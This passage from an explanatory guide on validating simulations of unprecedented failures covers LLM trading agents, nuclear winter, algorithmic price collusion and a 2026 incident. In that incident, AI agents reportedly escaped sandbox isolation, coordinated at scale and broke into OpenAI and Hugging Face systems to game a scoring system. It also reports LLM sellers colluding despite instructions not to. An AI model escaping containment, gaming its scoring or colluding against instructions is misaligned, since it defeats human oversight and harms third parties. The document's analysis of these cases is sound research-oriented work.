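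The lockdown forecast was also about a new regime, and it succeeded because the team looked for evidence about each mechanism. Few industries had ever lost most of their workers at once, so past GDP figures could not show the effect. But analysts knew which inputs a factory could do without, and the index of home working did not depend on a pandemic. For trading agents, the equivalent would be to collect the selling instructions and measure how much buyers offer at lower prices. Field data may later provide a fuller test, as they did for pricing algorithms.

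### Agents that have read about the past

Re-running history is less reliable when the agents are LLMs, because their training data may describe the episode. For a simulation of March 2020, that data may include both the sharp fall in share prices and the recovery. Some agents may sell early because they were trained on accounts of the crash, and the simulation will reproduce it for the wrong reason. Others may buy near the bottom because they were trained on accounts of the recovery, which would make the simulated market look safer than a real one, where traders don't know what will happen next.

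The first kind of error can make a test almost worthless. Suppose a modeller thinks her simulation has a 20% chance of using the right mechanism, and that a simulation with the right mechanism would reproduce the past crash 90% of the time. If a simulation with the wrong mechanism would reproduce it 30% of the time, a successful run raises her estimate from 20% to 43%. If the agents' memories let a simulation with the wrong mechanism reproduce the crash 80% of the time, a successful run raises her estimate only to 22%.

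*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 papers on LLMs that trade, most of which tested their agents on historical prices. For 16 of them, it mattered whether the models had been trained on data from the test period. Eleven of the 16 reported nothing about this, five reported something, and none documented it fully for every model and period tested. One paper explained when GPT-3.5's training data ended but also ran experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The two market simulators, StockAgent and TwinMarket, were among the five that reported something. Xu and colleagues chose the papers by hand, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field, and missing documentation does not prove that the results are biased.

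Their main point is that the usual precautions often solve a different problem:

- Giving agents only documents dated before each trade keeps later news out of the inputs, but the LLM may already have learned that news in training.
- Asking the LLM what it remembers about the period can reveal a leak. If it recalls nothing, a differently worded question might still bring the memory out.
- Removing names and dates may leave enough context to identify the episode, and it also changes the task.
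- Testing on a period after the LLM's training data ended reduces the exposure, but the developer's stated cut-off date is hard to verify. If performance drops, the cause may be lost memory or simply a different market.

A cleaner solution is to use an LLM trained only on text from before the episode, provided the text is reliably dated. For most modellers, it is more practical to test on an episode after the LLM's training cut-off, which leaves few crises to choose from. Each new version of an LLM leaves even fewer, because its training data usually run later.

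Information about the future can also enter through the modeller's choices. One of the reviewed papers justifies its choice of cryptocurrencies by their market values in June 2024, although its tests of rising and falling markets are set in 2023. It does not say when the choice was made, so hindsight may have influenced it. None of the reviewed papers reconstructed which assets were available at each date or dealt with those that later disappeared. A study of failures that selects companies from a list of today's largest ones leaves out those that collapsed, which are the cases that matter most.

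Another paper, on a trading agent called FinMem, chose the agent's attitude to risk by checking which setting earned the most during the test period, which turns the test into calibration. As with repeated series of test runs, trying more settings makes it more likely that one will do well by luck. Running each setting several times shows how much the LLM's answers vary, but Xu and colleagues point out that it creates no new market history and does not correct for choosing the best-performing setting.

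Even a backtest without leakage would not show whether many agents could cause a crash. In a typical backtest, one agent buys and sells at recorded prices, so its orders have no effect on the market. Xu and colleagues conclude that such a test cannot establish systemic risk, and they suggest simulations that vary how many agents share an LLM, how much money they control and how easily others can trade with them. Researchers would need to check each order's simulated effect on the price against the effect of real trades of a similar size.

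## Test the parts and use partial precedents

The Oxford team could forecast the effect of a lockdown because it found separate evidence about each part of the economy's response. A modeller studying a failure that has never occurred can do the same by writing the failure as a causal chain and looking for evidence about each link. That evidence can come from experiments on single links, from small versions of the whole system, and from partial precedents, which are real events that share one or more links with the failure.

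### What tests of single links miss

In Version B of the 100-agent market, 85 agents share a 4% selling limit. Bad news lowers the price, the fall reaches some agents' limits, those agents sell, and their sales lower the price far enough to reach more limits. The modeller can check each of these four steps separately, using price records, the agents' instructions, copies of the agents and measurements of real sales.

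If she is 80% sure of each of the four links and her doubts about them are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. It could be as high as 80% if a single mistake would break every link, or as low as 20% if no more than one link can be wrong.

She can also be right about each link on its own and still get the outcome wrong, because the links affect one another when they operate together, which is called coupling. After a 3% shock in version B, 89 agents sell in the second round, but her measurements of price impact come from days when only a few agents sold at once. If buyers run short and each of those 89 sales moves the price by 0.15 points instead of 0.1, the total fall is about 17.5%, not 13%. Neither the test of the agents nor the test of price impact, which never included so many sales, would reveal this. Models of power-grid blackouts have the same problem, since each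 line that fails shifts its load onto others.

A small version of the system includes some of the coupling, but it may be too small for the failure to develop. Suppose an exchange admits only ten of the agents. Their sales can lower the price by only one point, so a 3% shock leads to a fall of at most 4%, whether the full market would stop at 5.1% or drop by 13%. If the exchange instead used a share traded so little that each sale moved the price by a full point, ten agents could cause a 13% fall. But applying that result to the full market means assuming that a few buyers behave like many.

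### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to cool much of the Earth. A nuclear winter has never happened, but scientists have tested parts of the predicted chain of events for four decades. *Nuclear winter* (1983), a paper in *Science* by Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues, used models from research on volcanic eruptions. In many of the simulated wars of several thousand megatons, smoke and dust encircled the Earth within one to two weeks and cut average light to a few percent of normal. The paper described its results as "necessarily imprecise" but the most probable effects as serious.

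*Climate and Smoke* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1990) reappraised the team's original nuclear winter calculations, which had predicted that land would cool by an average of 10 to 25°C, and continental interiors by up to 35°C. Those calculations treated land and ocean separately. Oceans cool slowly and winds carry their warmth inland, so a model without this exchange exaggerates the cooling, especially near coasts. Better models of the land alone would not have fixed this error, which came from omitting the exchange.

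The 1991 Gulf War provided a partial precedent when Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Sagan, Turco and the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen based predictions about the fires on nuclear winter. Turco said that a month of burning could put three million tonnes of black smoke into the upper atmosphere. According to Discover (1992), the original nuclear winter scenario assumed that 75% to 90% of the smoke would escape being washed out by rain, on the reasoning that oil and water don't mix. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* (1991) reports that the British Meteorological Office and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory disagreed with the predictions and expected little effect on global temperatures, though smoke might cool the ground locally. Livermore's Michael MacCracken compared the worst plausible cloud to a bad day at Los Angeles airport.

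The sceptics were right about the global effect. *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, by Hobbs and Radke, describes research flights in spring 1991, when the wells were burning about 4.6 million barrels a day. Herring's *Radiative properties, dynamics, and chemical evolution of the smoke* found that the smoke generally stayed in the lowest 6 km of the atmosphere, where rain and snow soon removed it. But the smoke absorbed sunlight efficiently, taking in about 40% of the light it intercepted and scattering the rest.

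The Kuwait fires therefore supported one link in the theory, that such smoke blocks sunlight, and weakened the assumption that soot resists rain. They also showed that the scientists who proposed the theory could misjudge how high smoke would rise. But they were a poor test of whether a burning city would send smoke higher. Each oil well gave off about 300 megawatts of heat and the wells stood roughly a kilometre apart, so the fires produced many weak plumes, whereas the fires in a firestorm merge and feed one powerful column of rising air.

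Forest fires later provided evidence about smoke that does reach the stratosphere. This layer above the weather has almost no rain, so particles can stay there for years. In 2017, smoke from Canadian wildfires entered it and kept rising because the dark particles absorbed sunlight and heated the surrounding air. Smoke from Australia's bushfires did the same in early 2020. Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher* quotes Alan Robock, a climate scientist who has studied nuclear winter for decades, as saying that the Canadian smoke "validates previous nuclear winter research". His team had reproduced the smoke's rise with the climate model it uses to simulate nuclear war.

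That is good evidence that smoke in the stratosphere lifts itself and that intense fires can put it there, but "validates" is too strong a word for the whole theory. According to the article, a full-scale war between the United States and Russia would produce 150 million tons of smoke, 25,000 times the Canadian amount. A model that is right about a thin layer of smoke may be wrong about one that blocks most of the sunlight. The Canadian fires also burned trees, while a city fire would burn plastics, asphalt and fuel.

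### What the US National Academies concluded

At the request of the US Congress, the National Academies reviewed the evidence in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee examined each link in the causal chain separately, leaving out radioactive fallout. It ran no models and did not estimate how much any particular war would cool the Earth, but it proposed four scenarios for future modelling, ranging from a single detonation to 2,000 warheads. Many earlier studies had assumed far larger wars than today's arsenals would allow.

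The table sets its findings beside the partial precedents.

| Link | Evidence | How well it supports the link |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads start large city fires | Past city fires | Uncertain, because building materials and fire standards have changed |
| Fires lift smoke into the stratosphere | Kuwait and the wildfires | Mixed: weak, scattered fires did not, but intense forest fires did |
| Smoke stays up | Kuwait and the wildfires | Good for smoke in the stratosphere, poor for smoke below it |
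| Smoke cools the surface | Climate models, volcanic eruptions | The best understood link, though never tested with so much smoke |
| Cooling damages crops and societies | Studies of gradual warming | Weak, because sudden cooling would leave little time to adapt |

The National Academies judged that scientists can simulate the climate relatively well, but know much less about how nations would use their weapons, how cities would burn and how societies would respond. Uncertainty builds up along this chain. The committee noted the paradox that policymakers most need answers about the links scientists understand least. It also warned that the effects of smoke may stop growing in proportion to its amount once the smoke is thick enough, so researchers cannot simply multiply the Canadian result by 25,000.

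The committee proposed that several groups model each link, compare their results, and pass a low and a high estimate to the groups studying the next link. For example, if the fire modellers concluded that a given war would produce between 5 and 50 million tons of smoke (invented figures), the climate modellers would simulate both amounts. This would show how much of the final disagreement comes from the fires and how much from the climate models. But a fixed range cannot show feedback, such as smoke changing the rainfall that would have removed it, so the committee recommended models that simulate the fire and the atmosphere together.

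The report did not settle the argument, and *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided. The evidence for the later, physical links supports the claim that severe cooling is possible, but too little is known about city fires to defend a precise probability.

### Nuclear weapons without full tests

Tests of parts can be stronger evidence when the whole has been tested before. The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, and since then its weapons laboratories have assessed the warheads with computer models, laboratory experiments and inspections of ageing components. They compare margins with uncertainties. A margin is the distance between a quantity's expected value and the value at which the weapon would fail. If a component must deliver at least 100 units of energy and the laboratory expects 130, the margin is 30. If the estimate could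 be wrong by 10, the margin is three times the uncertainty. A ratio near or below one would be a reason to repair the weapon or investigate further.

The same calculation works for version B of the market. A 2% shock normally ends in a 3.1% fall, short of the shared 4% limit. Each sale would have to move the price by about 0.133 points, not 0.1, for the selling to reach that limit, so the margin is 0.033. If the modeller's measurement could be wrong by 0.01, the ratio of margin to error is 3.3. If buyers might withdraw and add as much as 0.05 to each sale's effect, the ratio is about 0.7, and she can't rule out a crash.

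The weapons laboratories know much more about where failure begins. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests before 1992, including some that failed or fell short of their predicted yield. The tests exercised the whole chain at once, including the coupling, and gave the laboratories results they could use to calibrate their models. Weapon designs have also stayed largely the same, while a firm may replace its trading agents every few months.

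In the market, the 0.133 comes from the model itself. If the modeller had misread the shared limit and it was really 3%, the ordinary 2% shock would set off the crash. A ratio of 3.3 would then be falsely reassuring, because it accounted for uncertainty in the effect of a sale but not in the limits.

### Can one system confirm a claim about another?

The Kuwait fires and the wildfires were real, so it was reasonable to expect some of the same physics in a burning city. Philosophers of science disagree about the harder case of experimenting on one kind of system to learn about another that researchers cannot access.

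Their main example is the black hole. Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s that black holes emit heat radiation, but it would be far too weak to detect against the background radiation of space. Quanta Magazine's *What Sonic Black Holes Say About Real Ones* (2016) recounts how the physicist William Unruh explained black holes to an audience in 1972 by asking them to imagine a fish screaming as it goes over a waterfall. Once the fish passes the point where the water falls faster than sound travels, its friends upstream can no longer hear it. In 1981 Unruh proposed studying such fluids to learn about black holes, because similar equations govern sound near that point and light near a black hole. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting the equivalent of Hawking's radiation in an extremely cold gas.

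Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that such an experiment can confirm a claim about black holes if certain conditions hold. Their account has five steps:

1. A model describes the laboratory system accurately enough for the purpose, under stated conditions.
2. Another model does the same for the target system.
3. The two models have the same mathematical form.
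4. Researchers want to know how the target behaves but cannot observe it.
5. They produce the behaviour in the laboratory system and infer that the target behaves in the corresponding way.

The second step is the difficult one, since nobody can check the model of the target where it matters. Dardashti and colleagues therefore require evidence from outside both models that the shared form is reliable. They illustrate this with gravity and the force between electric charges, both of which weaken with the square of the distance. The two forces match because space has three dimensions and the particles that carry them have no mass. Knowing this, physicists can expect the match to fail for a force with heavy carriers, such as the weak nuclear force, which follows a different rule.

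For black holes, they also want the effect to appear in several kinds of laboratory system, but did not claim that anyone had yet met these conditions. They regard computer simulation as the same kind of inference, with a programmed computer in place of the fluid, so the dispute matters for simulated markets too.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that the argument assumes what it sets out to show. To conclude anything about a black hole, a physicist must already accept that the equations apply to it and that unknown physics at extremely small scales doesn't interfere. Detecting real Hawking radiation would support those assumptions, but detecting its analogue in a cold gas cannot. On their view, the experiment neither confirms nor disconfirms anything about black holes, though it may give scientists reason to investigate further.

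In *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, Nappo and Cangiotti (2022) reject both accounts. They treat these experiments as ordinary scientific reasoning from physical similarities.

A calculation shows where the two main camps disagree. Suppose a researcher gives a crash a 50% chance in both a small test market and the real one. If the two markets are alike in every way that matters, the real one will do whatever the test market does; otherwise, the test gives no information about it. The test market then crashes. Her estimate of the chance of a real crash under the same conditions rises from 50% to 90% if she had given the markets an 80% chance of being alike, but only to 60% if she had given them a 20% chance. The crash gives her no evidence about whether 80% or 20% is right, which is Crowther and colleagues' point. Dardashti and colleagues acknowledge that they need separate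 evidence for the chance that the markets are alike.

Similarity is easier to judge for markets than for black holes, because a survey of the LLMs that real agents use would help a researcher compare the test market with the real one. The objection still applies to anything that appears only during a crash, such as the withdrawal of buyers. Researchers who build a test market without buyers who might leave have assumed that no such withdrawal will happen.

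### Four stages from simulation to deployment

For AI agents, developers can collect evidence about the parts before all of them operate together. Reid and colleagues recommend four stages, each of which exposes the developer to somewhat more harm and checks the assumptions of the one before:

1. Simulations and probing: simple scenarios give early clues about how the agents interact.
2. Sandboxed testing: the agents work under realistic constraints but in full isolation, or in a simulation calibrated to the real environment.
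3. Pilot programmes: the agents do real work on a small scale, with extra controls and human oversight.
4. Full deployment with monitoring: the developer watches for known failures and keeps ways to discover unknown ones.

If a stage contradicts an earlier one, Reid and colleagues advise investigating before going further. Suppose simulated agents sell within a minute of reaching their limits, but agents in the pilot take an hour because a person approves each sale. The simulation may still be right about the speed of a crash. They point out that the extra supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems, and here the delay will disappear when the supervision does.

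A pilot can also show the failure only if the trigger occurs while it runs. Suppose an exchange admits the 85 agents with the shared limit in groups of ten. After a 3% shock, each extra group would add a full percentage point to the fall, so the exchange could see the danger growing long before the fall reached 13%. But if such shocks come one year in ten, a one-year stage has a 90% chance of passing without one. The exchange can force a shock in the sandbox, but the buyers there are simulated, so it has to wait for a shock in the real market to see how real buyers respond. It should therefore use the pilot mainly to measure what it can observe without a shock, such as how many agents have identical instructions.

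In a public market, no single firm can hold back other firms' deployments, so the full coupling may begin operating without anyone deciding to move to stage four.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident of July 2026 is the best documented case of unplanned coordination among large numbers of AI agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during sandboxed cybersecurity tests, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. The models were running under reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model was the main driver.

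*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation on OpenAI's premises by two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the automated scoring system pass them anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that system worked.

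This is strong evidence for a claim of possibility, the least demanding of the five kinds of claim. Agents that nobody had told to cooperate can find one another, divide up work and cause harm outside their test. The harm also depended on interaction. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. A simulation in which agents can only imitate one another would miss this division of labour.

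Evidence about the mechanism is weaker. The impossible tasks gave many agents the same goal, and the shared channel let them pursue it together, so both probably mattered. But the incident had no comparison group with the channel and possible tasks, or with impossible tasks and no channel. A researcher could run those comparisons in a properly isolated copy of the test. The agents' written reasoning helps explain their choices, though it may not reflect how the model produced them.

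These numbers can't be turned into a rate for other settings. The 700 agents that joined the attack were 58% of the 1,200 that had already joined the message board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 3.5% of them joined the attack. Neither figure estimates the chance that a new group of agents would do the same, because the 700 influenced one another. For that purpose, the 700 count as one observation, as 30 runs of a single scenario can.

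The investigators acknowledge that their data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and that there was so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. These limits make the exact counts less certain but hardly affect the conclusion that hundreds of agents coordinated, which would hold even if the counts were far off.

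The incident also provides little evidence about whether safeguards would work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI can test this claim by running those guardrails on the recorded activity, but an alarm prevents harm only if someone responds in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Under the four-stage approach, OpenAI should have stopped testing after any one of those signs until it understood what had happened.

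The incident's support for a simulated failure elsewhere depends on which links the two share. It adds a good deal of credibility to a simulation in which agents from one developer pool information through an unplanned channel. It adds less to a simulation of price collusion, because the agents at OpenAI could all benefit from the same trick, while each seller in a cartel can profit by undercutting the rest. It adds almost none to the crash in version B, where the 85 agents never communicate and sell together only because they share a limit.

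## A worked case of pricing algorithms that colluded in simulation first

Researchers simulated collusion between learning algorithms before anyone had measured the effect of such software in a real market, so the case shows how a simulated interaction failure held up against later evidence. By the late 2010s, many firms were setting prices with software that learns from experience, and competition authorities worried that such programs might learn to keep prices high without being told to. Firms rarely disclose how their software works, and collusion is hard to recognise from prices alone, so Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues built their own algorithmic sellers and let them compete in a simulated market (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020).

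### How the sellers learned

The sellers used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning seller keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face and a column for each price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the total current and future profit from charging that price in that situation. The main experiment had two sellers and 15 possible prices. The situation was the pair of prices the sellers had charged in the previous period, so the table had 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

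In every period, each seller goes through four steps:

1. It finds the row for the previous period's prices.
2. It either charges the price with the highest estimate in that row or tries a price at random.
3. It observes its profit and its rival's new price.
4. It updates the cell it has just used and leaves the others alone.

The update is a weighted average:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next row)

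The learning rate α determines how much weight the latest experience gets, and the discount factor δ determines how much the seller values the next period's profit compared with this one's. Suppose the old estimate is 5.00, the profit is 0.30, the best estimate in the next row is 5.20, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 4.94), or about 5.04, so the estimate for this price rises slightly.

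The sellers started by choosing prices entirely at random and experimented less over time. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, a seller still chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but less than 2% of the time after a million. The sellers had no prior knowledge of the market, could not communicate, and had no instruction to collude.

Each product cost 1 to make. Two sellers who competed for a single period would each charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.9. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. A session ended once neither seller's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods in a row.

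### Profits above the competitive level

They measured collusion by the profit gain:

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

where π is the average profit per seller at the end of the session, πN is the profit under competition and πM is the profit under monopoly. If a seller would earn 100 under competition and 150 under monopoly, a profit of 142.5 is a gain of 85%.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and speed of exploration, and the average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination. They then kept one of these and changed the market.

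| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| Two sellers, large random changes in demand | 70% |
| Two sellers, 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller entering and leaving at random | Under 60% |
| Two sellers that care little about future profit (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

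The last row is a check on the simulation. Sellers that care little about the future have no reason to give up a quick gain from undercutting, so they should not be able to collude. The 15 available prices did not include the exact competitive price, which alone could produce a gain of up to 12%, so a gain of 16% is close to none. Sellers that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish a rival, also earned little more than competitive profits.

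### What happens after a price cut

High prices alone do not prove collusion, which also requires rivals to make undercutting unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learning sellers restricted output, and so raised prices, even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory. Those sellers had probably failed to learn that producing more would increase their profits.

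Calvano and colleagues tested whether their sellers punished price cuts. They waited until the sellers had settled, forced one to cut its price for one period, and then let both choose freely. When both had been charging 1.78, the other seller cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, mostly within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and cost the seller that made it 3% to 4% of its long-run profit on average.

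After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. A system that simply drifted back to its usual prices would not do this, so Calvano and colleagues interpret it as punishment. They also calculated whether either seller could have earned more with a different strategy, given what its rival had learned. In about half of the sessions neither could, and on average a seller gave up only 0.2% of its profit.

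This evidence is much stronger than a count of runs with high prices, because the researchers intervened on the proposed mechanism and compared the result with settings where it could not operate. The evidence is weakest for the market with a seller that came and went, where punishment was mild and undercutting was often profitable, so the remaining high prices may partly reflect poor learning.

### Learning time, unfamiliar rivals and exploration

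The most obvious objection is that the sellers learned slowly. With settings in the middle of the range, a session took about 850,000 periods on average. A firm that reconsidered its price every five minutes would need about eight years, during which its costs, customers and rivals would change. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that profits began to rise long before learning was complete, that faster algorithms exist, and that firms presumably train their software in simulations before using it.

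But training in advance may not help much if the software then meets a different rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired each trained seller with one from another session, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to slightly below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The sellers had therefore learned something general about coordinating, but most of what they learned applied only to their original partner.

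Both sellers in the new pairs were still Q-learners of the same type. Real rivals may use different software, and Calvano and colleagues recognise that this could make coordination harder. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) reports no consensus among theorists, because some combinations of algorithms make markets more competitive and others less. Similar results across 10,000 settings of one algorithm do not show whether sellers using different algorithms would coordinate.

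A more technical dispute concerns exploration. A 2021 study by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that the sophistication of an algorithm's design affects how far prices rise above the competitive level. They analysed sellers that, like those of Calvano and colleagues, learn only from the price they charge. High prices from such sellers could be a mistake, because a seller that stops experimenting too early may never discover that a lower price would earn it more.

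Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that one set of sellers explores randomly and the other mechanically. A seller explores mechanically if, for example, all its estimates start too high. Each price it tries does worse than estimated, so it moves on to the next, and it may stop exploring once this no longer happens. They maintain that sellers that explore randomly learn genuine collusion. The forced price cuts support this for the 2020 experiment, but they don't show which kind of exploration commercial software uses.

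### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) was the first field study of widespread algorithmic pricing. It used the prices of 16,027 German petrol stations from January 2016 to December 2018. The record was unusually detailed because German stations have to report every price change to a public authority. Trade publications suggested that pricing software based on artificial intelligence became widely available in Germany in 2017.

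Nobody outside the industry knew which stations had bought a pricing algorithm, so the team inferred it from how often each station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival's change. For each of these three measures, they tested every week in a long window for a sudden shift and kept the week with the strongest statistical evidence. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the three shifts came within four weeks of each other. By this rule, 3,323 stations were adopters, about a fifth of the total. Stations with a shift in how often they changed prices went from about six changes a day to nine.

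Some of these stations are probably mislabelled. If all three shifts happened in random weeks, two of them would fall within four weeks of each other at about 15% of stations. But random dates would be spread evenly over the three years, and more than half of the adopters' dates fell in the spring or summer of 2017. The method was therefore very likely detecting real changes.

The next difficulty was that stations choose whether to adopt the software, and a well-run station might adopt it and also earn more for other reasons. A simple comparison showed almost no effect on margins, the difference between the pump price before tax and the wholesale price. The team suspected that such differences between stations were hiding the effect, so they used an instrumental variable, which influences adoption but should not otherwise affect the outcome. Their instrument was the share of other stations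 of the same brand that had adopted, since a brand's head office may subsidise or support new technology. The table shows the estimated changes in margin. The average margin at stations that had not adopted was 8.3 cents per litre.

| Market | Change in average margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| Only station in its postcode | +0.3 cents, not statistically significant |
| Station with at least one rival in its postcode | +0.9 cents (11%) |
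| Two stations, one adopts | No change detected |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 cents (38%) |

If the software only helped stations predict costs or demand, stations without rivals should benefit too. Assad and colleagues found no significant effect at those stations and concluded that the software raised margins by weakening competition. But the standard error for those stations was 0.5 cents, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.7 cents to a gain of 1.3 cents. The comparison is not decisive, because that range includes the 0.9 cents that the other stations gained.

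The comparison between pairs of stations is better evidence, because the change appeared only when both adopted. But it rests on few markets, since both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 postcodes with two stations.

A brand that introduced the software might also have changed its pricing policy in the same months, and estimates using this instrument would then include the effects of both changes. As a check, the team used the availability and quality of local broadband as a different instrument and found similar results for individual stations. Their broadband data were too coarse to distinguish two stations in the same postcode, so they could not check the 38% estimate this way.

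The estimates changed between versions of the study. An early working paper by Assad estimated that margins rose 28% where both stations adopted. For the final version, as Clark and Ershov summarise it, the team stopped using the size of price changes as a sign of adoption and added reactions to oil prices and weather. The estimated average rise in margins then went from 9% to about 15%, and the rise where all stations in a small market adopted was almost 40%. In both versions, margins rose more than average where all stations adopted, which makes that pattern more credible than any one of the percentages.

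### What the petrol data cannot show

Where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to match the other's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted. Assad and colleagues consider this consistent with algorithms gradually learning not to compete, as they did in the simulation.

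The timing matches the simulation only loosely. A station that reconsidered its price every five minutes would make about 105,000 decisions in a year, an eighth of what the Q-learning sellers typically needed. The stations' software must therefore have learned faster, had some training before deployment, or worked differently. The data also end in December 2018, which leaves only about six months of records after the first year for two stations that adopted the software in mid-2017.

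Several mechanisms could produce the same prices. A simple rule that instantly matches every price cut would also discourage undercutting, even with no learning. Assad and colleagues cite a model by Brown and MacKay in which competition between pricing algorithms raises prices without collusion. If both stations bought their software from the same supplier, the software might have coordinated their prices using data from both. Economists call this hub-and-spoke collusion, with the supplier as the hub.

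Sources disagree even about who supplied the software. A German trade magazine reported in 2017 that software from the Danish firm a2i Systems was available to German stations, and Harrington (2024) writes that stations there adopted it widely. The firm told Assad and colleagues that it was never active in Germany. Its published description of its method does not mention Q-learning or deliberate experimentation. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would at least show whether neighbouring stations use the same product.

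A forced price cut would test the mechanism directly. A regulator could obtain the software, run two copies in a simulated petrol market, and make one of them lower its price. Calvano and colleagues recommend that authorities test algorithms this way, which they cannot do with human managers. Their experiment with new pairs suggests that an algorithm that colludes with its usual rival may appear competitive in a short test against an unfamiliar one. The regulator should therefore use the actual rival's software or let the test run for long enough.

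### LLM sellers

LLM agents could largely remove the objection about learning time, because they start with general knowledge of markets. Huang and colleagues saw high prices within ten rounds in some runs, and report that telling agents not to collude often did not stop them.

But quick learning makes the cause harder to identify. An LLM may keep prices high because it was trained on descriptions of cartels, because it was prompted to be patient, or because it predicts that a rival would retaliate against a price cut. Forcing one LLM seller to cut its price and watching the others would help distinguish these causes, as it did for the Q-learners. The modeller would have to repeat the test with reworded prompts and with different LLMs on each side.

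### The law

The simulations exposed a gap in competition law, because courts usually look for communication between competitors and the simulated sellers never communicated. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own initiative would not break competition law in most countries, even if the software learned to collude. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, said it needed more evidence before recommending changes. A British expert panel said in 2019 that further evidence of algorithms coordinating by themselves might require a new legal approach.

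Calvano, Calzolari, the economist Joseph Harrington and colleagues proposed a direction for such a change in *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (2020). Clark and Ershov discuss prohibiting particular pricing rules, since investigators can find these rules in a program's code but can't observe how a manager decides on prices. An authority could also test software before firms use it and flag any program that punishes price cuts to keep prices high.

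Most American lawsuits over pricing software concern competitors that used the same software provider. Fisher (2025) lists cases about rented housing, hotels and payments by health insurers. In each, the plaintiffs allege that competitors gave the provider private data and accepted the prices it recommended. A court can decide such a case without finding that independent algorithms learn to collude, so these lawsuits are not evidence that the simulations were right.

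### How long the evidence took

Calvano and colleagues (2018) first released their simulation as a working paper, and Assad and colleagues (2020) had a draft of the field study by July 2020, about two years later. The peer-reviewed version of the field study, by Assad and colleagues (2024), appeared in a journal six years after the simulation and seven years after the software spread in Germany.

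The simulation came before the evidence, but stations were already adopting the software in 2017, a year before the working paper. By the team's own timing, many margins would have started to rise in 2018. The paper came too late to prevent the first adoptions, but if a regulator had read it in 2018 and started collecting data, the team would not have had to guess which stations used which software.

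The simulation showed that learning algorithms can keep prices high without instructions or communication, at least in the simulated market. The German data support the broader claim that prices can rise when competing firms all use pricing software, and the stations' quick reactions to price cuts resemble the simulated punishment. But the data do not confirm that the stations' software learned to collude. They also cannot be used to check the size of the simulated effect, because the simulation's 85% measures how far profits rose from the competitive level toward the monopoly level, while the German 38% compares margins with those in markets where neither station adopted the software.

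## Use sensitivity analysis to find which assumptions produce the failure

Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers kept profits high under every learning setting tested, but barely did so when they gave little weight to future profit. Anyone who doubts the result therefore knows to question the assumption about how much sellers value future profit. Sensitivity analysis searches for such assumptions systematically by measuring how a model's output changes as its inputs and assumptions vary. A modeller studying a failure that has never occurred can use it to find the few assumptions that produce the failure, then look for evidence about those.

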